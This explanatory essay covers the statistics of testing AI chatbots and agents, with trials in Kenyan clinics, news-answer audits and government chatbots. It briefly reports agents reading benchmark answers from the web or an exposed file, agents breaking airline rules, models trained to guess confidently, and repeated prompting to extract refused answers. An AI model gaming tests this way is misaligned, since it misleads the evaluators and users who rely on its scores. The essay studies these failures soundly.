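A chatbot reply that gives a claimant the wrong earnings limit is clearly a failure, but one that tells the claimant to phone the office is harder to classify. It may be the safest answer to an unusual question, but an office that bought the chatbot to shorten its telephone queue might count it as a failure. Lexin Zhou and colleagues, whose 2024 study Zhao discusses, got around this problem by counting correct, avoidant and incorrect answers separately. In the model families they tested, the versions that developers had adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. A single accuracy score would have shown the increase in correct answers but not the increase in plausible wrong ones.

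The office then needs someone to judge the replies. Experts disagree with each other, and claimants complain only about mistakes they notice. Developers often use a second model as the judge because it is quick and cheap, but such judges tend to give higher marks to longer answers and to answers in their own model's style. Several judges may agree because they share a bias, so Zhao recommends checking any judge against cases that experts have audited. Changing the judge or the marking rules can also change the measured failure rate, even if the chatbot stays the same.

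### The rule of three

Suppose the office wants to show that its chatbot fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests. It tests the chatbot on n requests, drawn independently from its operational profile, and finds no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of a clean run that long is (1 − p)ⁿ. The office can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest p it cannot rule out satisfies

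(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the office needs about 30,000 requests without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000. At 1,000 requests a week and €5 a check, that would take 30 weeks and cost €150,000. A bound of 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 requests and cost €15,000.

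A very good system can fail this test. If the chatbot's true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, it would have a 22% chance of handling 30,000 requests without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, its chance would be 74%. The office can allow for some failures by testing longer. With one failure, it needs about 47,000 requests to reach the same bound.

The same reasoning applies when failures are more common. Zhao imagines a company that will accept a customer-support chatbot only if it can show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes end in a serious failure. The estimated rate from testing is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the chatbot yet. The true rate may well be low enough, and if failures kept occurring at 1.8%, about 1,500 independent conversations would show this.

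Even a failure rate so low that it is hard to demonstrate can leave many people with wrong answers. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 requests and receives 10 million a day will fail about 1,000 times a day. A benefits office that sends it 1,000 questions a week would see a failure about once every ten weeks. A developer whose model serves thousands of offices therefore has reason to demand a far lower rate than any one office would.

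### Why a clean record may prove less

The rule of three assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose the office reaches 30,000 by writing 3,000 questions and asking each in ten slightly different ways. If all ten versions of a question always succeed or fail together, the office has effectively tested 3,000 questions, and its upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Real tests usually fall between this case and full independence. Zhao notes that requests can also be linked because they come from the same user, draw on the same stored documents or reach the server during the same incident.

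A test that leaves out some kinds of requests that users make can misestimate the failure rate by any amount. If 1 in 1,000 real requests concerns a new disability payment that no test question mentions, and the chatbot gets all of them wrong, these requests alone produce a failure rate ten times the target of 1 in 10,000. Testing another 30,000 requests with the same gap would halve the calculated upper bound on the failure rate without making it more accurate.

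Judges' mistakes also weaken the result. If the judge notices only 80% of failures, a clean record over 30,000 requests shows a failure rate below 1.25 in 10,000. False alarms add work, because someone would have to read all the rejected replies to find the real errors. A judge who wrongly rejects 1 good reply in 1,000 would reject about 30 in the test, while a chatbot that fails at the target rate would make only about three real errors.

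A test result also applies only to the version of the service that was tested. The model, its hidden instructions, the documents it searches and the filters on its replies may all change. Zhao cites a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. If a developer updates its model every three months, an office that needs 30 weeks to collect its test requests will never finish testing a version before it is replaced. Statisticians have methods for carrying evidence over from an earlier version, but these require reasons to think that the new version is at least as good on the same questions, and a better average score is not enough to show that.

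Repeated testing can also mislead the office. If it tests 20 chatbots that each have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, on average one will pass, and the office may buy that one believing it is better than the rest.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some industries set targets too strict for this kind of test to verify in practice. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single system. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the test would take about 34 years.

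In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish the level of reliability that life-critical software needs. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side, so that one could make up for another's failure. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and they found no adequate way to prove that. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar view of testing the same year, and Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are relatively modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that extremely high reliability is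 hard to demonstrate this way.

NASA engineers concluded that such software needs formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. A reactor shutdown system can have a precise specification, such as inserting the control rods when the temperature passes a stated limit. Nobody has written a comparable specification for answering any question about housing support helpfully and correctly. Most uses of language models do not need failure rates as low as aviation's, but testing could not support a developer's claim to have achieved them.

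### The Princeton reliability study

Two systems with the same failure rate can differ in ways that matter to users. One may always fail on the same few questions, which an office can then send to its staff, while the other fails at random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such differences by testing agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

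The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service worker who can issue refunds and change bookings. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and sometimes made the agent's tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded.

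Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* is an online table of results for 12 measurements, grouped under four headings borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. The scores below come from this table and run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Scores of the 15 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources | 0.69 to 0.84 |
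| Predictability | How closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success or failure | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when wording, data formats or tools change | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, such as charging a wrong amount, and how serious the breaches are | 0.77 to 1.00 |

The overall reliability score, the average of the first three, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rapid gains in accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. As of late November 2026, the newest model in the tracker was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, so it doesn't show whether reliability has risen faster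 in later models.

#### Outcome consistency

The formula for outcome consistency shows why a fairly accurate agent can be hard to depend on. If an agent succeeds at a task in a proportion p of its attempts, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

On a given task, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, because in both cases users know what to expect. It scores 0 if it succeeds half the time, (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0.81 if it succeeds 95% of the time.

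Developers sometimes report whether an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. The first figure is useful to a programmer who can run the agent again and keep the version that works. The second is closer to what an airline needs to know, because each passenger who asks for a refund gets one answer, and passengers in the same position should get the same one.

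Outcome consistency in the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero wherever they could. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the developer's servers. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

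#### Changes of wording

Most agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but less well when a request was reworded. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and missing words, while keeping all the information. The most robust agent kept 96% of its accuracy and the least robust kept 76%.

The drop was larger on GAIA than on τ-bench for several models. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few possible actions, so it may still choose the right one after a slight misunderstanding. An agent searching the open web for GAIA can start with a wrong search that makes each later step worse. A benefits chatbot probably falls between the two, since its answers are open-ended but it can work from a fixed set of regulations.

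### Problems with the averages

The agent with an overall reliability score of 0.87 completed 74.6% of its tasks. The score averages different kinds of measurements, so it doesn't mean that the agent works 87% of the time. Some of the score's components also have peculiarities that affect how it compares with accuracy.

Robustness was already close to its maximum for many agents, so a third of the score had little room to rise. If an agent gained 0.10 in both consistency and predictability, its overall score would rise by less than 0.07. How far reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on the scale. From the lowest-ranked agent in the tracker to the highest, accuracy rises by 58 points and reliability by only 18. Reliability lags by much less when measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, which falls by more than half for reliability (from 0.31 to 0.13) and by about 70% for accuracy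 (from 83% to 25%).

The predictability score also rises with accuracy, so it is a poor measure of anything separate from accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always reports 100% confidence scores 0.5 if it gets half its tasks right and 0.8 if it gets 80% right, even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore reflect greater accuracy, which would strengthen the researchers' conclusion.

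Five attempts per task are too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it never does, because it can't succeed on exactly half of five attempts. Its score averages 0.2. For a task that an agent solves 80% of the time, the score averages 0.49 instead of 0.36. The researchers had earlier made the opposite mistake, with a formula that gave 0 to every task on which an agent's attempts did not all agree. The researchers corrected it after readers pointed it out, and said that the score should describe the attempts they observed. An office that wants to predict future behaviour needs more attempts.

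Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because it would hide rare disasters. The safety score has the same problem. The agent that ranked second for reliability scored 0.97 for safety, yet it broke at least one rule in about 6% of its tasks. GPT-4o judged which actions broke the rules and how serious the violations were, so both figures also depend on its judgment.

The benchmarks also had faults. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26. Solving all 26 would show only that an agent's failure rate on similar tasks was below about 11%. On GAIA, some agents had found the answers online, and others could have read them in a file that the test software left accessible. The group blocked access to the answers and tested newer models, but reliability still lagged behind accuracy.

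In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave reasons why they might be wrong. Their choice of measurements is partly subjective, and although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress is not necessarily slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, reliability would be perfect within three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. Reliability might also stop mattering if accuracy became high enough. For high-stakes, unsupervised work, they put that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.999% accuracy would take 300,000 requests without an error.

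### Knowing which answers are wrong

An office could use a fallible chatbot much more safely if staff could tell from its confidence which replies to check. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Researchers measure it by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer had higher confidence, which would be about 0.5 if confidence were assigned at random.

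Calibration is of little use if a model's confidence doesn't also distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two chatbots each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first reports 70% confidence in every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated. The second reports 95% confidence in its right answers and 30% in its wrong ones, and would be perfectly calibrated only if those figures were 100% and 0%. But an office could find all 30 of the second chatbot's errors by checking only its low-confidence answers, while it would have to check all 100 of the first chatbot's answers to find the same number.

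Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, while discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent in the tracker (80.0%) scored 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than guessing, and the best score was 0.75. These results do not depend on how the researchers averaged the dimensions. They are the study's most worrying results for an office that hopes to check only doubtful replies.

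How well the agents' confidence matched their results depended heavily on the type of task. On τ-bench, every agent was overconfident, and for most of them, setting aside low-confidence cases worked no better than setting aside cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. On GAIA, agents were better calibrated, and Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. An office therefore can't assume that confidence scores that work on one type of task will work on another.

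Researchers who can see a model's internal probabilities might get better warnings from them than from these self-assessments. But most customers cannot see them, and Steyvers and colleagues found that readers tend to judge how far to trust an answer by its wording.

### Why models guess

A model that cannot detect its own errors will sometimes hallucinate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace the problem to two stages of a model's development.

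In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text, which can teach it spelling because spelling follows recurring patterns. A little-known person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model answers; it could avoid the error by saying "I don't know".

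Later training could teach a model to say when it does not know an answer, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by saying it does not know, so developers who train and choose models for high scores will favour those that guess.

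OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, which made nearly three times as many errors. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that scoring caused the difference. The percentages also do not estimate everyday error rates, because SimpleQA's creators chose questions that were difficult for earlier models.

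Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model in advance how many. If the model is told to answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty should be t / (1 − t) points. At t = 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so declining to answer is better.

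The benefits office can work out its thresholds from the earlier figures. A correct reply saves €10 and a wrong routine one loses €50, so the chatbot should answer a routine question only when it is more than 83% likely to be right (50 / 60). A wrong reply about earnings costs €500, which raises the threshold to 98% (500 / 510). The chatbot gets 30% of earnings questions wrong on average, so the office should let it answer only those where there is special reason to expect a correct reply.

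Better scoring removes the incentive to guess, but the model must still be able to tell a doubtful answer from a sound one. Princeton's discrimination results suggest that many models cannot do this well, at least when someone asks them directly. A model that declined at random would make fewer errors only because it gave fewer answers. Any office comparing chatbots should therefore consider both the share of questions each one answers and its error rate on those answers.

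### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks ask a model each question once or a few times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, instead gave models the same requests many times. The requests came from a benchmark of risky subjects, and a response counted as a failure if it was harmful, did not refuse when it should have, or made no sense.

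*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes an experiment that sent each request to Gemma 3N, a small Google model, 100 times at each temperature, a setting that controls how random the responses are. The model failed in 5.5% of responses at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1, so turning down the randomness removed only about a quarter of the failures. A second experiment compared four models, including GPT-4o. Some models looked similar after three responses to each request but had clearly different failure rates when Broadwater collected more responses.

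If a request produces a failure 5% of the time, a tester who tries it three times has an 86% chance of seeing no failures. In 100 attempts, at least one failure is almost certain. This matters most for harmful requests, because someone who wants a forbidden answer can keep asking. If a model refuses 95% of the time, 20 independent attempts give that person a 64% chance of getting an answer.

Broadwater argues that tests with few repetitions substantially underestimate risk. That is true of the chance that a given request will ever cause a failure, but not of the average failure rate. If testers try enough different requests once each, at the same settings, they will get the right average. They need repetition to learn how the failures are distributed across requests. An average of 5% could mean that 5 requests in 100 always fail, which a developer may be able to fix, or that all 100 fail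 one time in 20, which is much harder to guard against.

The failure rates may not be typical of current chatbots. The models were small or old, one researcher did the work, and the two papers give different sizes for the main set of requests (about 90 and about 225). The method is still cheap enough for a benefits office to copy. The office could choose its 50 most important questions and ask the chatbot each one 60 times, for 3,000 replies. If a question got no wrong replies, its failure rate would be below about 5%, at least for that exact wording.

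Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly exposes unstable answers but can miss consistent errors. If the chatbot has learned last year's earnings limit, it may give that figure 60 times out of 60, and only checking it against the current regulation will reveal the error.

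## Trials and audits in working services

To find out what happens to people who act on a chatbot's replies, researchers have to follow the system in a working service and count its successes as well as its failures. Asking it the same question 60 times in a test does not show this. Researchers also need to know how well the service performed without AI. Two studies in Kenyan clinics measured that baseline, but most evaluations of news assistants and government chatbots have not.

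### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. In 2025 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. Whenever a clinician finishes part of a record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far and a summary of the relevant guidelines to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must open a red alert before continuing, but they can then ignore it.

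*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly chosen half of its clinicians to get the tool. A panel of 108 doctors then marked the errors in the records of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

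Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits, or 5.5 per 100. If that is 16% of the original errors, clinicians' diagnostic error rate without AI was about 35%. The same calculation gives about 57% for treatment errors. With AI Consult, the rates were still about 29% for diagnosis and 49% for treatment.

These rates depend on strict and rather inconsistent marking. When two doctors marked the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. Inconsistent marking usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it does not account for the tool's benefit. A bigger problem is that the doctors saw only the written record. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Some may have asked patients the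 same questions as their colleagues but recorded more of the answers. History-taking errors, which depend most on what the clinician writes down, fell by 32%, more than any other kind.

#### Health outcomes

Better records did not clearly improve patients' health. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

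OpenAI paid for that study and helped analyse it. The Gates Foundation paid for a second one, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Penda was still involved, and two of the researchers hold stock options in it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no part in the design or analysis. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and again used GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 without it.

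The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing who had used the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

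After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate changed direction, to 23% lower odds of failure in the AI group. Adjustment mattered because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

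The trial's results therefore make a large short-term benefit unlikely but do not rule out a small one. Its designers planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions. Even a small benefit might be worthwhile, because the model cost only about four US cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, according to an analysis the researchers added after the trial.

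AI Consult again did well in the panel's review of 2,000 records. Clinicians using it had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The contrast with the patients' results is plausible because many people recover from a minor infection whatever the clinician prescribes. Doctors in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial.

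Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her find a probable heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed it. If she had missed the defect, the child might have seemed no worse two weeks later, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

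#### Responses to the alerts

The panel in the second trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision on whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, this suggests that clinicians more often relied on it too little than too much.

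Clinicians are more likely to over-rely on the model when the light is green. In the first study, doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the model's last rating of the treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The lights were informative, but a clinician who took green to mean that the treatment was right would have been wrong in about a third of those visits. For the choice of diagnostic tests, error rates were about 30% for all three colours, so the lights were almost uninformative.

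Neither study found a case in which the tool's advice caused serious harm. In the second trial, independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to it. By the rule of three, finding no such harm among 4,693 patients rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,600. Patients can also be harmed when nobody sees a correct alert. In the first study's comparison group, Penda ran the model without showing clinicians its output. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain, died after the model had produced several red alerts. An infant in the AI group also died early in the study, when the software did not reliably display red alerts.

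#### AI-written clinical notes

Other tools write the record, usually from a recording of the consultation. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from notes written this way and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, and an omission rate of 3.45%. A rate per sentence can understate the problem. If errors were independent, a note of 30 sentences would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination, though many hallucinations would be trivial.

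That experiment tested drafts that no doctor had corrected or signed. By improving the model's instructions, the researchers reduced major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. A fairer comparison would have doctors and the model write notes on the same consultations. Agweyu and colleagues cite a small Japanese trial closer to that design, in which a model drafted notes with a clinician involved. These notes were better than notes clinicians wrote alone and no less accurate, but as with AI Consult, better notes do not necessarily improve patients' health.

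### Answers to news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published an audit of AI assistants in October 2025. According to Radiodays Europe, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 core news questions in 14 languages. Their journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, according to an EBU press release (2025).

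The 45% is the share of answers in which a journalist found at least one significant problem of any kind. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that 81% of answers had some kind of problem, so 36% had only minor ones. Journalists used editorial judgment to separate minor problems from significant ones, which may be one reason results differed between broadcasters. Journalists at DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found notable flaws in 53% of the answers they marked, while those at the BBC found significant issues in 37%.

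Much of the 45% total comes from poor sourcing. Journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. More than half of the answers with a significant issue, or 25% of all answers, had no major accuracy problem. Only 14% of all answers had a significant issue but no serious sourcing problem. Gemini also raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

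The 20% figure is therefore closer to an error rate than the 45% figure, which is not the share of answers that were wrong. Even 20% is high for people who rely on the answers without checking. Sourcing problems do a different kind of harm. A reader cannot easily confirm a correct answer that has no source, and may believe a false claim attributed to the BBC because she trusts the BBC.

The journalists did not mark ordinary news articles or search results by the same rules, so the audit has no human baseline. Older research suggests that such a baseline would be far from perfect. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier asked people cited in local stories in 14 American newspapers to check those stories, and they reported errors in 61%. That figure is not directly comparable with the EBU's, because people in a story notice small mistakes that other readers would miss. The broadcasters also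 compete with AI assistants for audiences, so outsiders have a reason to repeat the marking.

#### Later results

The assistants had improved before the audit. According to the EBU and BBC, the share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% in its first study to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures at a United Nations event in July 2026. The products have changed since October 2025.

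Newer evidence comes from *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first in a planned series of reports by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that researchers asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The assistants were generally right and resisted well-established misinformation, but they had more trouble with facts that change. Several gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, a rate the government had replaced with £9.95 in 2025. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

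Some mistakes came from the assistants' calculations. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals. The subtraction was correct, but the answer of 12,210 included the arrivals on 1 August. Full Fact collected about 7,700 answers if every assistant answered every question each day. These answers covered only 22 questions, which is too few to estimate how often people get wrong answers to the questions they ask.

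### Government assistants

In 2026 the British government opened a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, to everyone who uses its mobile app. The chatbot uses the guidance on the government's website to answer questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services, and now runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots run by the team that built the chatbot. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks.

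The chatbot's accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Experts and automated tools marked an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance. Many of the answers marked inaccurate were correct but covered only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, then of every 100 such questions, about 79 got a fully accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 got none.

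Some of the other results rest on less evidence than they seem to. The service reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but it analysed only 45 survey responses from the app pilot (the percentages match 33 and 29 people). From sampling error alone, the first figure could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%, and the users who replied may have been unusually keen. All 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful response failed. By the rule of three, this puts the success rate of similar attempts below about 0.6%, but more skilled attackers may do better.

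Users told researchers that the chatbot saved them time, in some cases by sparing them a phone call. It took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. But the Government Digital Service published no comparison with how long people take to find the same information by phone or on the website, or how often they find the right answer. It says the chatbot is more accurate on government questions than popular AI assistants, which does not help someone choose between the chatbot and a call centre. The results also do not show how many people acted on a wrong answer, or what harm this did them.

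In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government assessed the chatbot through user testing and "independent evaluation" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The accuracy figures, however, come from the Government Digital Service itself. Its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot had a quiet release on 26 March and that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions by mid-May. It also says that performance matched the recent pilot, but gives no new scores. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) puts the app's registered users at 563,000 at the time, so fewer than 2% of them had tried the chatbot.

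#### Errors in official guidance

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that evaluators check facts against the government's own pages. This is a sensible way to catch hallucinations, but it cannot catch mistakes in the pages themselves. That limitation also matters for America.gov, a chatbot the White House launched after an executive order of 29 September 2026, which runs on Gemini and Grok and answers from official sources.

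In CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, a reporter sent the chatbot 37 questions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn in December 2025. A federal judge paused that change in March 2026, which restored the recommendation. When the reporter asked about the vaccine in three different ways, the chatbot followed the CDC's December page every time and did not mention the court's order. It had told the reporter that it generally prefers the most recent official source. An evaluator who compared its answers only with the December page would have marked them correct. One reporter's questions cannot establish an error rate, but they exposed a fault that could affect every parent who asks about the vaccine.

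#### Assistants for civil servants

Evaluations of AI office assistants have mostly measured time saved. After 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024, the Government Digital Service reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day. Participants estimated the saving themselves, so it may include time they later spent correcting the output. The figure also doesn't measure whether the public received better or faster service.

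The Department for Business and Trade also evaluated Copilot among its own staff that autumn. Users were mostly satisfied, but the department found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive. Evaluators also watched people work and found, as a satisfaction survey would not have, that those using Copilot to analyse data in Excel were slower and produced worse results than those without it.

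### The same errors against different alternatives

Suppose a benefits office installs a chatbot that performs like GOV.UK Chat. Of every 100 suitable questions, it answers 79 correctly and 9 incorrectly, and declines to answer 12. As before, a correct answer saves a claimant €10 and a wrong one about a routine matter costs €50. The 100 claimants gain €790 from the correct answers and lose €450 from the wrong ones, a net gain of €340. If they ask when the phone line is closed and they would otherwise get no answer, they are better off relying on the chatbot.

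During the day, claimants could phone the office instead. If its staff answer all 100 questions and get 97 right, the claimants gain €970 and lose €150, a net gain of €820. That is €480 more than they gain by using the chatbot, although the chatbot's error rate has not changed. If waiting on the phone cost each caller more than €4.80, the chatbot would again be the better choice.

Relying on a chatbot can be unjustified even when claimants have no alternative. If all the questions were about part-time earnings, where a wrong answer costs €500, the nine errors would cost €4,500 and the claimants would be better off with no answer. Incomplete answers may cost less than these figures assume, which is a reason for evaluators to report them separately from false statements.

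### From trial sites to ordinary services

In the first month of Penda's 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in that month, a change that could have been due to chance. Managers then coached the clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them, and showed each one how often they resolved alerts compared with their peers. In this period, the rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% and treatment errors fell by 13%. A clinic that buys the same software without the coaching may get the smaller effect.

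The extra care also took time in the first study, where the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. In the second trial, which added no incentives to use the tool, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. A clinic with a crowded waiting room might not be able to spare three more minutes per patient, and neither study measured what happened to people who gave up waiting.

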